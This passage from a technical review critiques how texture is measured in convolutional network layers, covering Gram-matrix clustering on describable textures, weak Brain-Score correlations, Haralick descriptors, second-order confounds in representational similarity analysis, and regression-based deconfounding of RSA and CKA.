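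Searching Google and Flickr for these words gave about 100,000 pictures. Online workers kept only those almost entirely filled with texture, and three workers voted on each of these. Cimpoi and colleagues then checked the best 200 or so for each word by hand and kept 120, or 5,640 in total. Because texture fills the frame, the dataset avoids the grey backgrounds that distorted the energy descriptor in the MEG study.

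The 47 classes overlap. Cimpoi and colleagues note that marble can be veined, stratified and cracked at once, so they collected additional labels. People also notice much more than one adjective conveys. In *Describing Textures using Natural Language* (2020), five people described each picture freely, and their descriptions contained nearly 17 phrases per picture on average, covering colour, shape and material as well as pattern.

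### Half the available information

De Paolis and colleagues used 12 networks trained on ImageNet: AlexNet, Inception-v3, three DenseNets, five ResNets and two VGG networks. They computed a Gram matrix for each of the 5,640 pictures at five layers of each network. For each layer, they then built a representational dissimilarity matrix (RDM) containing 15.9 million distances between pictures.

They did not correlate these RDMs with any other RDM. Instead they grouped the pictures by hierarchical clustering, the stepwise merging that Hatamimajoumerd and Talebpour applied to their curves. They stopped at 47 groups and measured how much a picture's group reveals about its label, using mutual information:

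$$MI = H(\text{label}) - H(\text{label}\mid\text{group}).$$

H is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. With 47 equally common labels, H(label) is log₂ 47, or about 5.55 bits, and groups that matched the labels perfectly would recover all of it. Random groups would score zero on average, except that the raw estimate is biased upward by about 0.27 bits, which the researchers corrected for.

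Mutual information rose with depth in most networks but never exceeded about 2.7 bits. At that maximum, 2.85 bits of uncertainty remain, so knowing a picture's group narrows the options from 47 words to the equivalent of about seven equally likely ones. This is a substantial amount of structure for a method that didn't use the labels.

de Paolis and colleagues conclude that the Gram representation is "far from perfect". Part of the shortfall probably comes from the labels. A cluster that mixes banded and striped pictures loses information by this measure, although many people would mix them too. If every class had one twin that nobody could tell apart from it, even a perfect observer would fall one bit short. The study has no human score to serve as a ceiling.

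The distance measure may account for more of it. De Paolis and colleagues used Euclidean distance between Gram matrices and describe no step to equalise their overall size. Gram entries are products of activations, so doubling the activations quadruples them. Consider a layer with one channel for vertical edges and one for horizontal edges, which seldom respond in the same place:

| Picture | Vertical entry | Horizontal entry |
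|---|---|---|
| Strong stripes | 4 | 0 |
| Faint stripes | 1 | 0 |
| Faint chequers | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The strong and faint stripes are 3 apart, while the faint stripes and faint chequers are only 0.71 apart. Clustering would put the two faint pictures together even though the Gram matrices clearly distinguish stripes from chequers. A supervised classifier could learn to ignore the difference in strength, so the Gram matrices may contain more than 2.7 bits.

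The rise with depth is also ambiguous, because some of it could come from recognising objects that typically have a given texture. Late Gram matrices identify objects nearly as well as the full network does, and ImageNet's labels include "honeycomb" and "spider web", while the texture words include "honeycombed" and "cobwebbed". De Paolis and colleagues relate the rise to evidence that intermediate areas of the visual system process texture. They report no results for networks with random weights, so it's unclear how much of the score, or of its rise, depends on training.

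### Twelve networks and Brain-Score

De Paolis and colleagues mainly asked whether networks that resemble the brain more closely also group textures more as people do. They measured brain resemblance with Brain-Score, a public set of benchmarks for how well a network predicts neural recordings from several visual areas and human behaviour in object recognition. They correlated each network's Brain-Score with the mutual information of its best layer.

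None of the seven correlations was significant. The paper does not give the confidence intervals below. They come from Fisher's transformation, which converts r to artanh r. The standard error of artanh r is about 1/√(n−3), or 1/3 for 12 networks.

| Brain-Score measure | r | p | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | −0.130 | 0.68 | −0.66 to 0.48 |
| All neural benchmarks | −0.165 | 0.60 | −0.67 to 0.45 |
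| Behaviour | −0.029 | 0.92 | −0.59 to 0.55 |
| V1 | −0.229 | 0.47 | −0.71 to 0.40 |
| V2 | −0.262 | 0.41 | −0.73 to 0.37 |
| V4 | −0.063 | 0.84 | −0.61 to 0.53 |
| IT | −0.104 | 0.74 | −0.64 to 0.50 |

De Paolis and colleagues state in their abstract that there is "no connection" between the two qualities, and infer that texture perception involves mechanisms other than those such networks usually model. The data can't support that, because with 12 networks a correlation has to exceed about 0.58 in size to be significant, and the study would miss a true correlation of 0.5 more than half the time. A study would need roughly 29 networks for an 80% chance of detecting it. The result does count against a strong positive relation, of 0.6 or more.

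Even these intervals assume that the 12 networks are independent. Five are ResNets and three are DenseNets, and the networks within each family differ mainly in depth, so the real intervals are probably wider.

Some of the scores are also suspicious. The appendix to de Paolis and colleagues' preprint lists the Brain-Score values they exported in September 2025. ResNet-50 scores 0.395 on V4 and 0.363 on IT, but ResNet-101, a deeper version of the same design, scores 0.062 and 0.066, and ResNet-152 scores 0.012 and 0.069. Both deeper networks do well on behaviour, where ResNet-101 has the highest score of all 12 networks (0.440). Failed or missing benchmark runs seem a likelier explanation for the low scores than a near-total loss of resemblance to the brain.

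These two networks strongly affect the V4 result because the other ten all score between 0.355 and 0.396. The gap between the pair and the rest accounts for about 98% of the variance in V4 scores. The correlation of −0.063 therefore mainly reflects the fact that the two deepest ResNets had about average mutual information. The pair also affects the overall average, where ResNet-101 would move from eighth place to first if it had ResNet-50's neural score.

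The choice of layers adds a further problem. De Paolis and colleagues say that they picked layers at comparable relative depths, but for Inception-v3 the appendix lists only the first five convolutions, which come before the Inception modules that make up most of the network. Mutual information generally rises with depth, so this choice may well understate what Inception-v3 can do. Inception-v3 also has the second-highest average Brain-Score, so an understated value would push the correlation down. (For each ResNet, the appendix lists the same layer twice, which may be a typing error.)

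A better test would include more varied networks. *Texture Representations in Deep Vision Models* (2026) compares VGG-19 with three vision transformers, which use attention instead of convolution. But only one of the networks is convolutional and each model has a different training objective, so it would be hard to attribute any difference to architecture.

### What Haralick's descriptors would add

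De Paolis and colleagues provide a large set of texture-filled pictures, human labels, and RDMs from many layers, which is much of what an audit needs. They include no texture statistic computed independently of the networks, but a Haralick RDM of the same 5,640 pictures would add one. Clustering it in the same way would show how many of the 2.7 bits simple pixel statistics can provide. It would also show whether Gram RDMs become less similar to such statistics in deeper layers.

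Cimpoi and colleagues tested filter banks and other texture descriptors on the dataset, but not co-occurrence matrices. The closest published scores come from Bello-Cerezo, Bianconi and colleagues (2019), in *Comparative Evaluation of Hand-Crafted Image Descriptors vs. Off-the-Shelf CNN-Based Features*. They gave each test picture the label of its nearest neighbour among the reference pictures. This rule uses only distances between pictures and their labels, so it tests much the same thing as an RDM. The table compares accuracy on the describable textures with average accuracy on 14 sets of uniform textures photographed under constant conditions:

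| Features | Describable textures | Uniform textures |
|---|---|---|
| Colour histogram | 14.4% | 83.1% |
| Colour co-occurrence | 15.0% | 90.1% |
| Colour co-occurrence, rotation-invariant | 16.9% | 90.6% |
| Local gradient directions (SIFT) | 31.6% | 84.5% |
| ResNet-50 | 60.8% | 91.4% |

On the describable textures dataset, the co-occurrence features are more accurate than guessing (2.1%), but barely more accurate than a colour histogram, which contains no information about spatial arrangement. The co-occurrence features include contrast, correlation, energy, entropy and homogeneity within and between colour channels, at three distances and in four directions. The main tables leave out the result for Haralick's original grey-level version on this dataset. It was not among the five best hand-crafted descriptors, so it probably scored no more than the fifth, at 21.0%.

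A Haralick RDM would therefore be unlikely to reproduce much of the human grouping. The descriptors could still be useful for an audit, since a layer could encode contrast faithfully even if contrast is a poor predictor of whether people call a picture "cobwebbed". But if Haralick groups matched human labels weakly and Gram matrices matched them better, that would suggest that the networks capture something about these textures beyond grey-level pairs.

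On uniform textures, the rotation-invariant co-occurrence features come within a percentage point of ResNet-50, and on one set of wood flooring they beat it, 62.1% to 53.0%. An auditor could therefore find that Haralick descriptors and features from the same network agree closely on one collection and little on another. *FLEX-LBP* (2026), which learns a descriptor from brightness comparisons between neighbouring pixels, shows the same pattern. It beats ResNet-50 features on the flooring but loses to them on materials whose test pictures come from an unseen sample. For textures photographed in the wild, *A self-supervised learning approach to deep filter banks for texture recognition* (2026) cites findings that vision transformers generally do better than both convolutional networks and hand-crafted descriptors.

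The missing comparison would need little computing time. Bello-Cerezo and colleagues measured 0.79 seconds per image for grey-level co-occurrence features, so the whole dataset would take about 75 minutes. The main confound to watch for would be photographic contrast. Halving a picture's photographic contrast cuts Haralick's contrast to a quarter, and does the same to the pre-rectification Gram entries of filters whose weights sum to zero. Both RDMs would therefore partly reflect differences in photographic contrast, and would correlate for that reason alone.

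Giving every picture the same mean and variance before computing either statistic would remove most of this effect. The auditor should then count Haralick's contrast and correlation as one descriptor, because only differences in variance make their RDMs differ.

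## Networks that use different features and still match in representational similarity analysis

Two networks can produce nearly identical RDMs while relying on different features of the image. This happens when images that are close together in one feature are also close together in the other. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022), in *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, call this a second-order confound. An ordinary confound, such as grass behind every cow, only has to correlate with a label, while a second-order confound must also reproduce which labels are close to each other. The paper's four studies explore how a feature can meet this stricter requirement.

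### Two systems that agree on one dataset

The simplest study uses points on a plane instead of images. One system compares two points x and y by the straight-line distance between them, and the other by the angle between them as measured from the origin. Their similarity scores are

$$k_1 = e^{-\|x-y\|^2/2\sigma^2}, \qquad k_2 = \frac{x\cdot y}{\|x\|\,\|y\|},$$

where σ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance.

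Dataset A has 50 "birds" scattered around the point (1, 8) and 50 "bicycles" around (8, 1). Dataset B has "dogs" around (1, 1) and "aeroplanes" around (8, 8). The two centres are 9.9 apart in both datasets, but the centres in A lie in different directions from the origin (a cosine of 0.25), while those in B lie in the same direction (a cosine of 1). Both systems therefore separate the groups in A, and their similarity tables correlate strongly. Only the distance-based system separates the groups in B, and the correlation there is low.

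Dujmović and colleagues call the high score on dataset A a mimic effect, and the change in score between datasets A and B a modulation effect. Neither system changed between A and B, so the agreement on A must have come from how its points were arranged.

### One pixel per category

The researchers then tried this with real networks. They trained VGG-16, a 16-layer convolutional network, on CIFAR-10, which contains small photographs in ten categories such as dogs and ships. They computed the 45 distances between categories in the network's last convolutional layer. Next they searched for ten positions in the image, one per category, whose distances from each other had a Spearman correlation above 0.9 with those 45. They added a single pixel to every photograph at its category's position and trained a second network on the altered photographs.

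The second network learned only the pixel. Its accuracy was perfect with the pixel and near chance without it, while the normal network did equally well either way. Yet on photographs with the pixel, the RSA score between the two networks was close to that between two normally trained networks. Scores were much lower for other networks, trained with pixel positions whose distances from one another were unrelated or opposite to the distances in the normal network. Without the pixel, all the scores were low.

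The networks with unrelated pixel positions did not match the normal network. They should have matched it if all the networks had learned the same features and differed only in their final classifying layers.

The choice of test photographs probably strengthened the match, though. Because photographs within a CIFAR-10 category vary widely, Dujmović and colleagues kept only the five in each category whose activations best matched the category's average. That leaves 50 photographs and 1,225 pairs, of which 1,125 are between categories. With photographs this typical, the RDM is close to a list of the 45 distances between categories, each repeated 25 times, and the researchers had picked the pixel positions to reproduce those same distances. I expect a weaker match on ordinary photographs.

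### Monkey and human recordings

A network can also match brain data while using different features. Dujmović and colleagues used recordings from the inferior temporal cortex (IT) of macaques that had viewed 3,200 pictures in eight categories. They added white patches of 5 by 5 pixels to the pictures, positioned so that the distances between patches mirrored the monkeys' RDM. A network that classified only by the patch matched the monkeys' RDM as well as a network trained on ImageNet and then on the unaltered pictures. This time the patch networks started from random weights, so features left over from ImageNet can't explain the match.

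Still, the researchers had derived the positions from the RDM they wanted to match, and natural features are unlikely to align with it so closely. In their last study, they instead placed pixels by hand using only the category hierarchy: inanimate objects near the top of the frame and animate ones near the bottom, humans to the left and animals to the right, with faces closer to other faces than to bodies. They compared the networks with human IT responses to the same 92 pictures that Hatamimajoumerd and Talebpour used in their MEG study. Averaged over five such layouts, the pixel networks matched human IT as well as a normally trained network did, and random positions gave significantly lower scores.

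The MEG study did not control for category, so its texture descriptors could match the brain for the same reason as the pixels if the descriptors' average values roughly follow the hierarchy.

Matching a normal network's score is a weaker result than matching the brain as closely as noise in the data allows. The studies also show only that a planted feature can produce such scores. Dujmović and colleagues call the mistaken inference "not just possible but also probable", but they later acknowledge that their results cannot show whether second-order confounds explain any published score.

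In *Predicting brain activation does not license conclusions regarding DNN-brain alignment*, Malhotra and Bowers (2024) looked for a confound already in the monkey data, where each object appears on a random background. They used linear regression to predict the monkeys' neural responses from a network's activations. For 168 test pairs, they gave the network either the picture the monkey had seen or the same object in the same pose on a different background. In the four networks they tested, swapping the background cut the explained variance by more than half.

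Much of the score therefore had little to do with recognising the object. The most likely explanation is that the neurons and the networks both respond to the background, which would be a real similarity rather than a mimic effect.

### Cats, dogs, aeroplanes and ships

In a texture audit, the corresponding danger is a layer that encodes only shape. Cats and dogs resemble each other in shape, in fur and in category all at once. Suppose that a layer responds only to elongation (an object's length divided by its height), and that four categories have these average values, which are invented:

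| Category | Haralick contrast | Elongation |
|---|---|---|
| Cats | 7 | 1.5 |
| Dogs | 5.5 | 1.8 |
| Aeroplanes | 1 | 4 |
| Ships | 2 | 5 |

The absolute differences give a Haralick RDM and an RDM for the layer:

| Pair | Contrast | Elongation |
|---|---|---|
| Cats and dogs | 1.5 | 0.3 |
| Aeroplanes and ships | 1 | 1 |
| Cats and aeroplanes | 6 | 2.5 |
| Cats and ships | 5 | 3.5 |
| Dogs and aeroplanes | 4.5 | 2.2 |
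| Dogs and ships | 3.5 | 3.2 |

The Spearman correlation between the RDMs is 0.66, although the layer carries no texture information of its own. All of the agreement comes from the split between animals and vehicles. Among the four pairs that mix an animal with a vehicle, the correlation is exactly zero, and the other two pairs are in opposite order. A table that records only whether a pair mixes animals with vehicles correlates with the contrast RDM at 0.83, better than the layer does. (Tied distances inflate that figure. With ρa, a version of Spearman's coefficient that van den Bosch and colleagues recommend for such tables, it is 0.69.)

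A significance test would not reveal the problem. With many pictures per category, shuffling the picture labels also breaks up the animal and vehicle groups, so the real correlation would easily exceed the correlations from shuffled labels.

A different set of images would show that the layer and the descriptor use different features. Suppose the set contains horses (contrast 1, elongation 1.6), zebras (contrast 6, elongation 1.5), plain mugs (contrast 1.5, elongation 1.0) and striped mugs (contrast 7, elongation 1.2). The dissimilarities from the same layer and descriptor now have a rank correlation of −0.49. This change in the score with the choice of images is called the modulation effect.

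Averages like these exaggerate the effect, because pictures within a category vary. Suppose a set has two equally large groups, and that both texture and shape differ between the groups by D standard deviations but are unrelated within each group. If the values are normally distributed, the Pearson correlation between the two tables of squared distances is, for a large set,

$$r = \frac{D^4}{D^4+16D^2+32}.$$

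| Gap between groups (D) | Correlation between RDMs |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.14 |
| 4 | 0.47 |
| 6 | 0.68 |

So the groups have to be quite far apart before a layer that encodes only shape gets a high texture score, but averaging can create that separation. Averaging pictures in batches of 25 before computing distances shrinks the spread within each group fivefold, which turns a gap of 2 into a gap of 10 and raises the correlation from 0.14 to 0.86. Studies that compare categories instead of single pictures are therefore more exposed to second-order confounds.

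### How much an explicit hypothesis helps

Dujmović and colleagues accept RSA when it compares a system with an RDM built from an explicit hypothesis, for example that differences in brightness drive the responses. They see a problem when the target RDM comes from another complex system that processes rich images. A Haralick RDM avoids this problem because it comes from a formula that anyone can inspect.

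I think this solves only half of the audit's problem. The auditor knows what the descriptor measures, but the layer is still a complex system, and the auditor doesn't know which features produced its distances. In the cats and ships example, the contrast RDM was completely explicit, and the match was still misleading.

An explicit RDM lets the auditor compare hypotheses by building further RDMs for elongation, colour, object size and category and seeing which fits the layer best. The auditor can also correlate these RDMs with each other before running the network. The correlation of 0.66 between contrast and elongation depends only on the pictures, so the auditor could have calculated it in advance and seen that this set would barely separate the two. The auditor could then remove the shared part by regression or find pictures in which contrast and elongation are less correlated.

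A model recovery simulation is a more demanding check. Researchers generate data from each candidate model and test whether their method identifies the model that produced the data. *Model–Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (2025) did this for neural network models of human similarity judgments. Its method identified the right model less than 80% of the time, even with millions of simulated judgments. The method fits each model to the data before scoring it, which plain RSA does not do, so the figure doesn't apply to plain RSA. But an auditor could easily run the same kind of test by simulating one layer that encodes only shape and another that encodes only texture, then applying the planned analysis to both.

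These precautions protect only against features that somebody has thought of, and nobody would have built an RDM for the position of a single pixel. Dujmović and colleagues know of no statistical method that completely eliminates unknown confounds in complex images. In a later workshop paper, *Inferring DNN-Brain Alignment Using Representational Similarity Analyses Can Be Problematic* (2024), Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues call for experiments that alter the images themselves.

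### What a later stage could decode

A different reply from defenders of RSA is that geometry describes the information a later stage could read out, whatever mechanism produced it. Kriegeskorte and Wei (2021), in *Neural tuning and representational geometry*, distinguish geometry from tuning, which is how each neuron's response depends on a property such as the angle of an edge. Tuning determines geometry, but different sets of tuned neurons can produce the same geometry. In their account, the geometry is enough to work out how well an ideal observer could perform a range of perceptual tasks.

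Harvey and colleagues add that shifting or rotating a set of activations doesn't change the accuracy of a linear decoder with an intercept and a penalty on squared weights. The usual similarity measures also don't change under these transformations. This gives some reason to connect geometry with function, although Harvey and colleagues also say that similar geometry may imply "not very much" about whether two systems perform similar functions.

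The decoding claim is correct within limits, because what a later stage can decode from a layer depends on the images, just as the RSA score does. In the invented example, a straight line can be fitted to predict contrast from elongation in cats, dogs, aeroplanes and ships. It explains 84% of the variance, so a later stage could estimate texture from this layer if it received only images from those four categories. For the horses, zebras and mugs, the same line predicts contrasts between 6.1 and 7.1, although the true values for horses and plain mugs are 1 and 1.5.

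Dujmović and colleagues give a similar answer. They agree that it is useful to ignore which neurons carry the information, but they object to also ignoring which property of the image the information is about. Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein go further and argue that what they call the decoder's dictum is false. The dictum holds that if researchers can decode information from a pattern of neural activity, this is strong evidence that the pattern represents that information.

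The dispute is partly about what "representation" means. Holists in the philosophy of mind hold that an internal state gets its meaning from its relations to other internal states. On that view, two systems with the same geometry have the same representations by definition. Externalists hold that meaning depends on how the state relates to things in the world. An auditor doesn't have to settle this, because whether a layer responds to texture depends on how the layer relates to the image. Even a holist would need to explain why two systems match on some sets of pictures but not on others.

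### Grujičić and underdetermination

In *Deep convolutional neural networks are not mechanistic explanations of object recognition*, the philosopher Bojana Grujičić argues that the evidence from RSA fits several mechanisms equally well, so it can't establish that a network recognises objects the way a brain does. One of the paper's arguments concerns shape and texture. People recognise objects mainly by shape and many convolutional networks rely on texture, yet the geometries of such networks resemble that of human IT. These findings can both be true if objects with similar textures also tend to have similar shapes. This is the mimic effect with natural features in place of planted pixels, though the evidence is indirect because one study measured the networks' reliance on texture and another measured their geometry.

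The other argument concerns the choice between correlation distance and Euclidean distance, which differ in that only Euclidean distance reflects the overall strength of a response. Grujičić describes a brain imaging study of how a face-selective area responds to heads turned at different angles. With correlation distance, the data favoured neurons that each prefer a single view over neurons that respond alike to mirror-image views, but with Euclidean distance both fitted equally well. Researchers seldom justify their choice of distance by its relevance to the task, though here it determined whether the data favoured one theory of face recognition over another.

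The choice of distance measure can also change the result of a texture audit. Suppose an auditor compares a picture of stripes with a copy that has half the photographic contrast. In a first layer where each filter's weights sum to zero and there are no added constants, every activation for the copy is half the original. The correlation distance between the two pictures is therefore zero, and an auditor who uses it would conclude that the layer treats them as the same. The Euclidean distance would be above zero, and Haralick's contrast is four times as high for the original picture as for the copy.

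Grujičić proposes choosing between measures by checking whether networks that a measure rates as similar also make similar errors, especially on unusual images such as silhouettes. *Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence* (2024) uses much the same criterion and describes which measures meet it as an open question. An auditor with several networks could adapt the test by altering the texture of pictures and checking whether the networks with higher Haralick scores change their labels more often. If they do, the score is tracking something the networks use. This would be stronger evidence than any single correlation, and the auditor could answer their question without a full account of the mechanism.

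### Networks that do the same thing and fail to match

A low score is also ambiguous. *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth, 2026) shows that symmetries in a network's inputs can make many internal codes equally good for the task even though their similarity matrices differ. Some of these codes keep features separate, while others mix them thoroughly. Ordinary training can also make a network drift between these codes, which changes its similarity matrix. A layer's match with a Haralick RDM could therefore rise or fall during training with no change in what the network can do.

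The bias towards simple features can also hide a real similarity. Lampinen describes a small network that learned to classify its inputs separately by an easy feature and a hard one. It did both perfectly on new inputs. In the layer just before the output, the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance and the hard feature about 5%. In RSA, networks trained on both features looked very similar to networks trained on the easy one alone and very different from networks trained on the hard one alone. When each network learned several features, networks trained only on hard features looked less similar to each other than to networks trained on easy ones.

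If texture is the easy feature and shape the hard one, a classifier that depends equally on both could appear to depend only on texture. The texture match would still be real because, as Lampinen notes, the easy features help cause the network's behaviour.

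## Removing shared similarity by regression and partial correlation

When a third feature makes two RDMs agree, an analyst can subtract that feature's contribution from both and correlate what remains. *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* (Cui, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) applies this method to comparisons between two networks, where the third feature is the similarity of the input images themselves. The same method works in a texture audit, but it can also remove the contribution of texture that the network learned.

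### Why random networks look alike

Cui and colleagues measured similarity with RSA and with centered kernel alignment (CKA). To compute CKA, an analyst first subtracts each unit's average over the images. For every pair of images i and j, the analyst then multiplies the two lists of activations entry by entry and adds up the products. The sum, K_ij, is large when both images activate the same units. A second layer gives a second table, L, and

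$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} K_{ij}L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} K_{ij}^2\,\sum_{i,j} L_{ij}^2}}.$$

The score runs from 0 to 1 and reaches 1 when the two tables are proportional. CKA is closely related to RSA, though this isn't obvious from the formula. According to van den Bosch and colleagues, it equals a cosine similarity between two RDMs after correcting for the dependence among their entries, provided the measurement noise is independent and equal across conditions.

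In their first demonstration, Cui and colleagues compared the first layers of two pairs of ResNet-18 networks on 20 CIFAR-10 photographs. One pair was a network trained on ImageNet and a copy fine-tuned on CIFAR-10. They made the other pair by adding heavy random noise to every weight in two copies of the ImageNet network. The trained pair had a CKA of 0.95, and the randomised pair had a CKA of 0.99.

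A short calculation shows why random networks agree. Take a 3 by 3 filter with independent random weights of mean zero and variance s², and two images that differ by Δ at each pixel. At any position, the difference between the filter's two outputs is a weighted sum of nine Δs, and its expected square is s² times the sum of their squares. Adding up over positions counts each pixel nine times, apart from those at the border, so the expected squared distance between the two feature maps is

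$$9s^2\sum_{\text{pixels}}\Delta^2.$$

With many filters, the actual distance is close to this expectation. Before rectification, a random first layer therefore roughly reproduces the distances between the raw pixels, so any two random first layers produce similar distances.

Cui and colleagues correct for this with a regression. Let K⁰ be the table of similarities between the raw images. For each network they compute

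$$\hat\alpha = \frac{\sum_{i,j} K^0_{ij}K_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} (K^0_{ij})^2}, \qquad dK = K - \hat\alpha K^0,$$

and then compare the two remainders instead of the original tables. After the correction, the randomised pair scored 0.43 and the related pair 0.72, which is the order one would expect.

Input similarity may not explain all of the 0.99. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that CKA is above zero even for unrelated layers, and that this baseline rises with the ratio of units to images. If each layer has d independent units of equal variance and there are n images, unrelated layers score about d/(n+d). With 20 images, that is 0.76 for 64 units and 0.96 for 512. Units in real layers are far from independent, so the true baseline is lower, but 20 images is still very few.

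RSA largely avoids this problem. The correlation between the upper triangles of two RDMs averages exactly zero across all possible shuffles of one RDM's image labels, however wide the layers are.

### Corrected RSA works only in early layers

In a larger test, Cui and colleagues trained 50 ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and compared each with the ImageNet network. Both kinds of training should produce similar early features, so a good measure should rate these pairs as more similar than pairs of random networks. They made the random networks by either adding noise to the ImageNet weights or shuffling the weights within each layer. A related pair counted as identified if its score exceeded the upper end of the 95% interval for random pairs. The table gives the percentage of related pairs identified in each block of two or three layers, first against the noisy networks and then against the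 shuffled ones.

| Block | RSA | Corrected RSA | CKA | Corrected CKA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 / 88 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
| 2 | 0 / 28 | 100 / 100 | 94 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
| 3 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 8 | 0 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
| 4 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 28 | 100 / 100 |
| 5 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 4 |
| 6 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 2 |
| 7 and 8 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |

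Corrected RSA identifies every related pair in the first two blocks and almost none after that. Cui and colleagues suggest that ImageNet and CIFAR-10 may produce different high-level features because they contain different classes. They also suspect that after several nonlinear layers, input similarity no longer contributes as an added term, in which case subtracting a multiple of K⁰ can't remove it.

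The regression formula may contribute to the problem because, as written, it has no intercept. This doesn't matter for CKA, whose centred tables average zero, but distances are never negative, so their average is normally above zero. Suppose three pairs of images have pixel distances of 1, 2 and 3, with distances of 3, 4 and 5 in one layer and 4, 5 and 6 in another. Each layer's distances are just the pixel distances plus a constant. A regression line through the origin leaves remainders of 1.14, 0.29 and −0.57 in the first layer and 1.71, 0.43 and −0.86 in the second. The rank correlation between these remainders is 1, so the layers still appear to match perfectly after the correction. With an intercept, the remainders would all be zero. Ordinary partial correlation includes an intercept, and an auditor should use one too.

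Cui and colleagues also tried subtracting the previous layer's table instead of the input's. Corrected RSA then identified every related pair in the third block, but it did worse in the second (44% against the noisy networks). They warn that this version discards information from all earlier layers. This version measures what a layer adds, so a texture statistic that the first layer computes and later layers pass on would disappear from the later layers' scores.

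The correction helped unevenly elsewhere. It raised the rank correlation between CKA and the similarity of the models' training domains from 0.80 to 0.90 for fine-tuned image models, and from −0.36 to 0.92 for language models. But when the researchers used CKA to predict differences in accuracy on corrupted photographs, the average correlation rose only from 0.139 to 0.145.

### From raw pixels to object category

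A texture audit compares a layer with a formula instead of a second network, so the auditor has to reconsider what to subtract. The raw-pixel RDM is a poor choice. If two images are unrelated pixel by pixel, with means μ₁ and μ₂ and variances σ₁² and σ₂², their average squared pixel difference is

$$(\mu_1-\mu_2)^2 + \sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2.$$

This expression doesn't include the spatial arrangement of the grey levels, so two crops of the same lawn are as far apart as any two unrelated pictures with the same means and variances. It also adds the variances, while a texture RDM depends on differences, so the auditor needs a separate RDM of the differences in variance to control for photographic contrast.

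Object category is usually the more serious confound. Suppose a layer's RDM correlates at 0.40 with a Haralick RDM and at 0.60 with a category RDM, which records whether two images have the same label. The Haralick and category RDMs correlate at 0.50 with each other. The partial correlation between layer and texture, after regressing category out of both, is

$$\frac{0.40 - 0.60\times 0.50}{\sqrt{(1-0.60^2)(1-0.50^2)}} = \frac{0.10}{0.69} \approx 0.14.$$

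Variance partitioning presents the same information as shares. Texture alone explains 0.40² = 16% of the variance in the layer's distances, and category alone explains 36%. A regression with both as predictors explains

$$\frac{0.40^2+0.60^2-2(0.40)(0.60)(0.50)}{1-0.50^2} \approx 37.3\%.$$

Adding texture to category therefore gains 1.3 percentage points, which is texture's unique share. The other 14.7 of texture's 16 points are shared with category, whose unique share is 21.3 points.

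An auditor would conclude that the layer has a fair amount to do with texture from the first correlation alone, but very little from the partial correlation alone, and the three correlations aren't enough to determine which conclusion is right.

### The shared part belongs to neither feature

Shared variance is the variance in the layer's distances that either RDM could predict. It would look the same whether the layer encoded shape and animals of one kind happened to have similar fur, or the layer encoded fur and the labels followed from it. Assigning it to category because category has the higher correlation would assume that the layer encodes category, which is what the analysis is meant to test.

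Regressing out category can remove all evidence of texture from a network that uses nothing else. Suppose a network computes Haralick's contrast and outputs 1 above a threshold and 0 below it, and the threshold separates patches of grassland from patches of water without error. The output RDM is then identical to the category RDM, so regressing out category leaves only zeros. Real classifiers move in this direction in their later layers, where training pulls images with the same label together. The correction removes more of the texture information from networks that are better at converting texture into labels.

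The opposite error occurs when the control RDM measures the confound badly. Suppose a layer encodes only shape, and shape distances correlate at 0.5 with texture distances. The auditor has no shape measurements and uses category instead, which correlates at 0.8 with shape and, through shape, at 0.4 with texture. The partial correlation between layer and texture is then

$$\frac{0.5-0.8\times0.4}{\sqrt{(1-0.8^2)(1-0.4^2)}} \approx 0.33.$$

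A third of the correlation remains after the adjustment, even though the layer encodes no texture. The adjustment removes none of the correlation due to a feature that nobody measured, such as the planted pixel.

The shared part of the explained variance can even be negative. If the layer in the first example correlated with texture at only 0.10, texture alone would explain 1% of the variance, but adding it to category would explain another 5.3 percentage points, so the shared part would be −4.3 points. This happens because texture distances correlate negatively with the layer's distances once category is held constant (a partial correlation of −0.29). Since the shared part can be negative, it doesn't measure an amount of anything in the layer, and it's safer to treat it as a description of how the predictors overlap.

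### Choosing images before measuring

Researchers can reduce the overlap in advance by picking images for which the competing RDMs correlate weakly. Groen, Greene and colleagues (2018) did this for scene photographs in *Distinct contributions of functional and deep neural network features to representational similarity*. They wanted to know whether people's behavior and brain responses group scenes by the actions possible there, the objects in them, or the visual features in a late layer of a convolutional network. These three properties are correlated in ordinary photographs.

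Groen and colleagues drew 10,000 random sets of 30 scene categories and computed the correlations between the three RDMs for each. They then kept drawing until a set had lower correlations than any of the first 10,000. In the final set, the three RDMs correlated at 0.23 to 0.26.

Twenty people viewed the scenes in an MRI scanner and later arranged them on a screen by similarity. Together the three RDMs explained 50.3% of the variance in the average arrangement. Of that explained variance, 37.6% was unique to actions, 29.0% to network features and 1.4% to objects. All three shared 8.4%, compared with 27.4% in an earlier study that used 311 categories without this selection.

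The brain data gave a different result. In the parahippocampal place area, a region that responds strongly to scenes, all three RDMs correlated significantly with the region's RDM when tested separately. Only the network features remained significant in the partial correlations, and they uniquely accounted for 71.1% of the explained variance, compared with 0.3% for actions. Without the partial correlations, the researchers could have reported that this region represents what people can do in a scene.

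The same selection would help in the texture example. In standardised terms, the layer's distances are 0.13 times the texture distances plus 0.53 times the category distances, plus a remainder. If the auditor found images for which texture and category correlated at 0.25 instead of 0.50, and the weights stayed the same, the shared part would fall from 14.7 points to 5.4. Some overlap would remain, which is why *Social-affective features drive human representations of observed actions* partitioned the variance in people's judgments of videos even though its features correlated only weakly. The paper also fitted the regressions on one part of the data and scored them on another.

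The selected images are no longer a random sample of any population. A layer may respond differently to grassland that looks like water than to ordinary grassland, and no statistical test on the selected images can detect this difference.

### Scaling the descriptors

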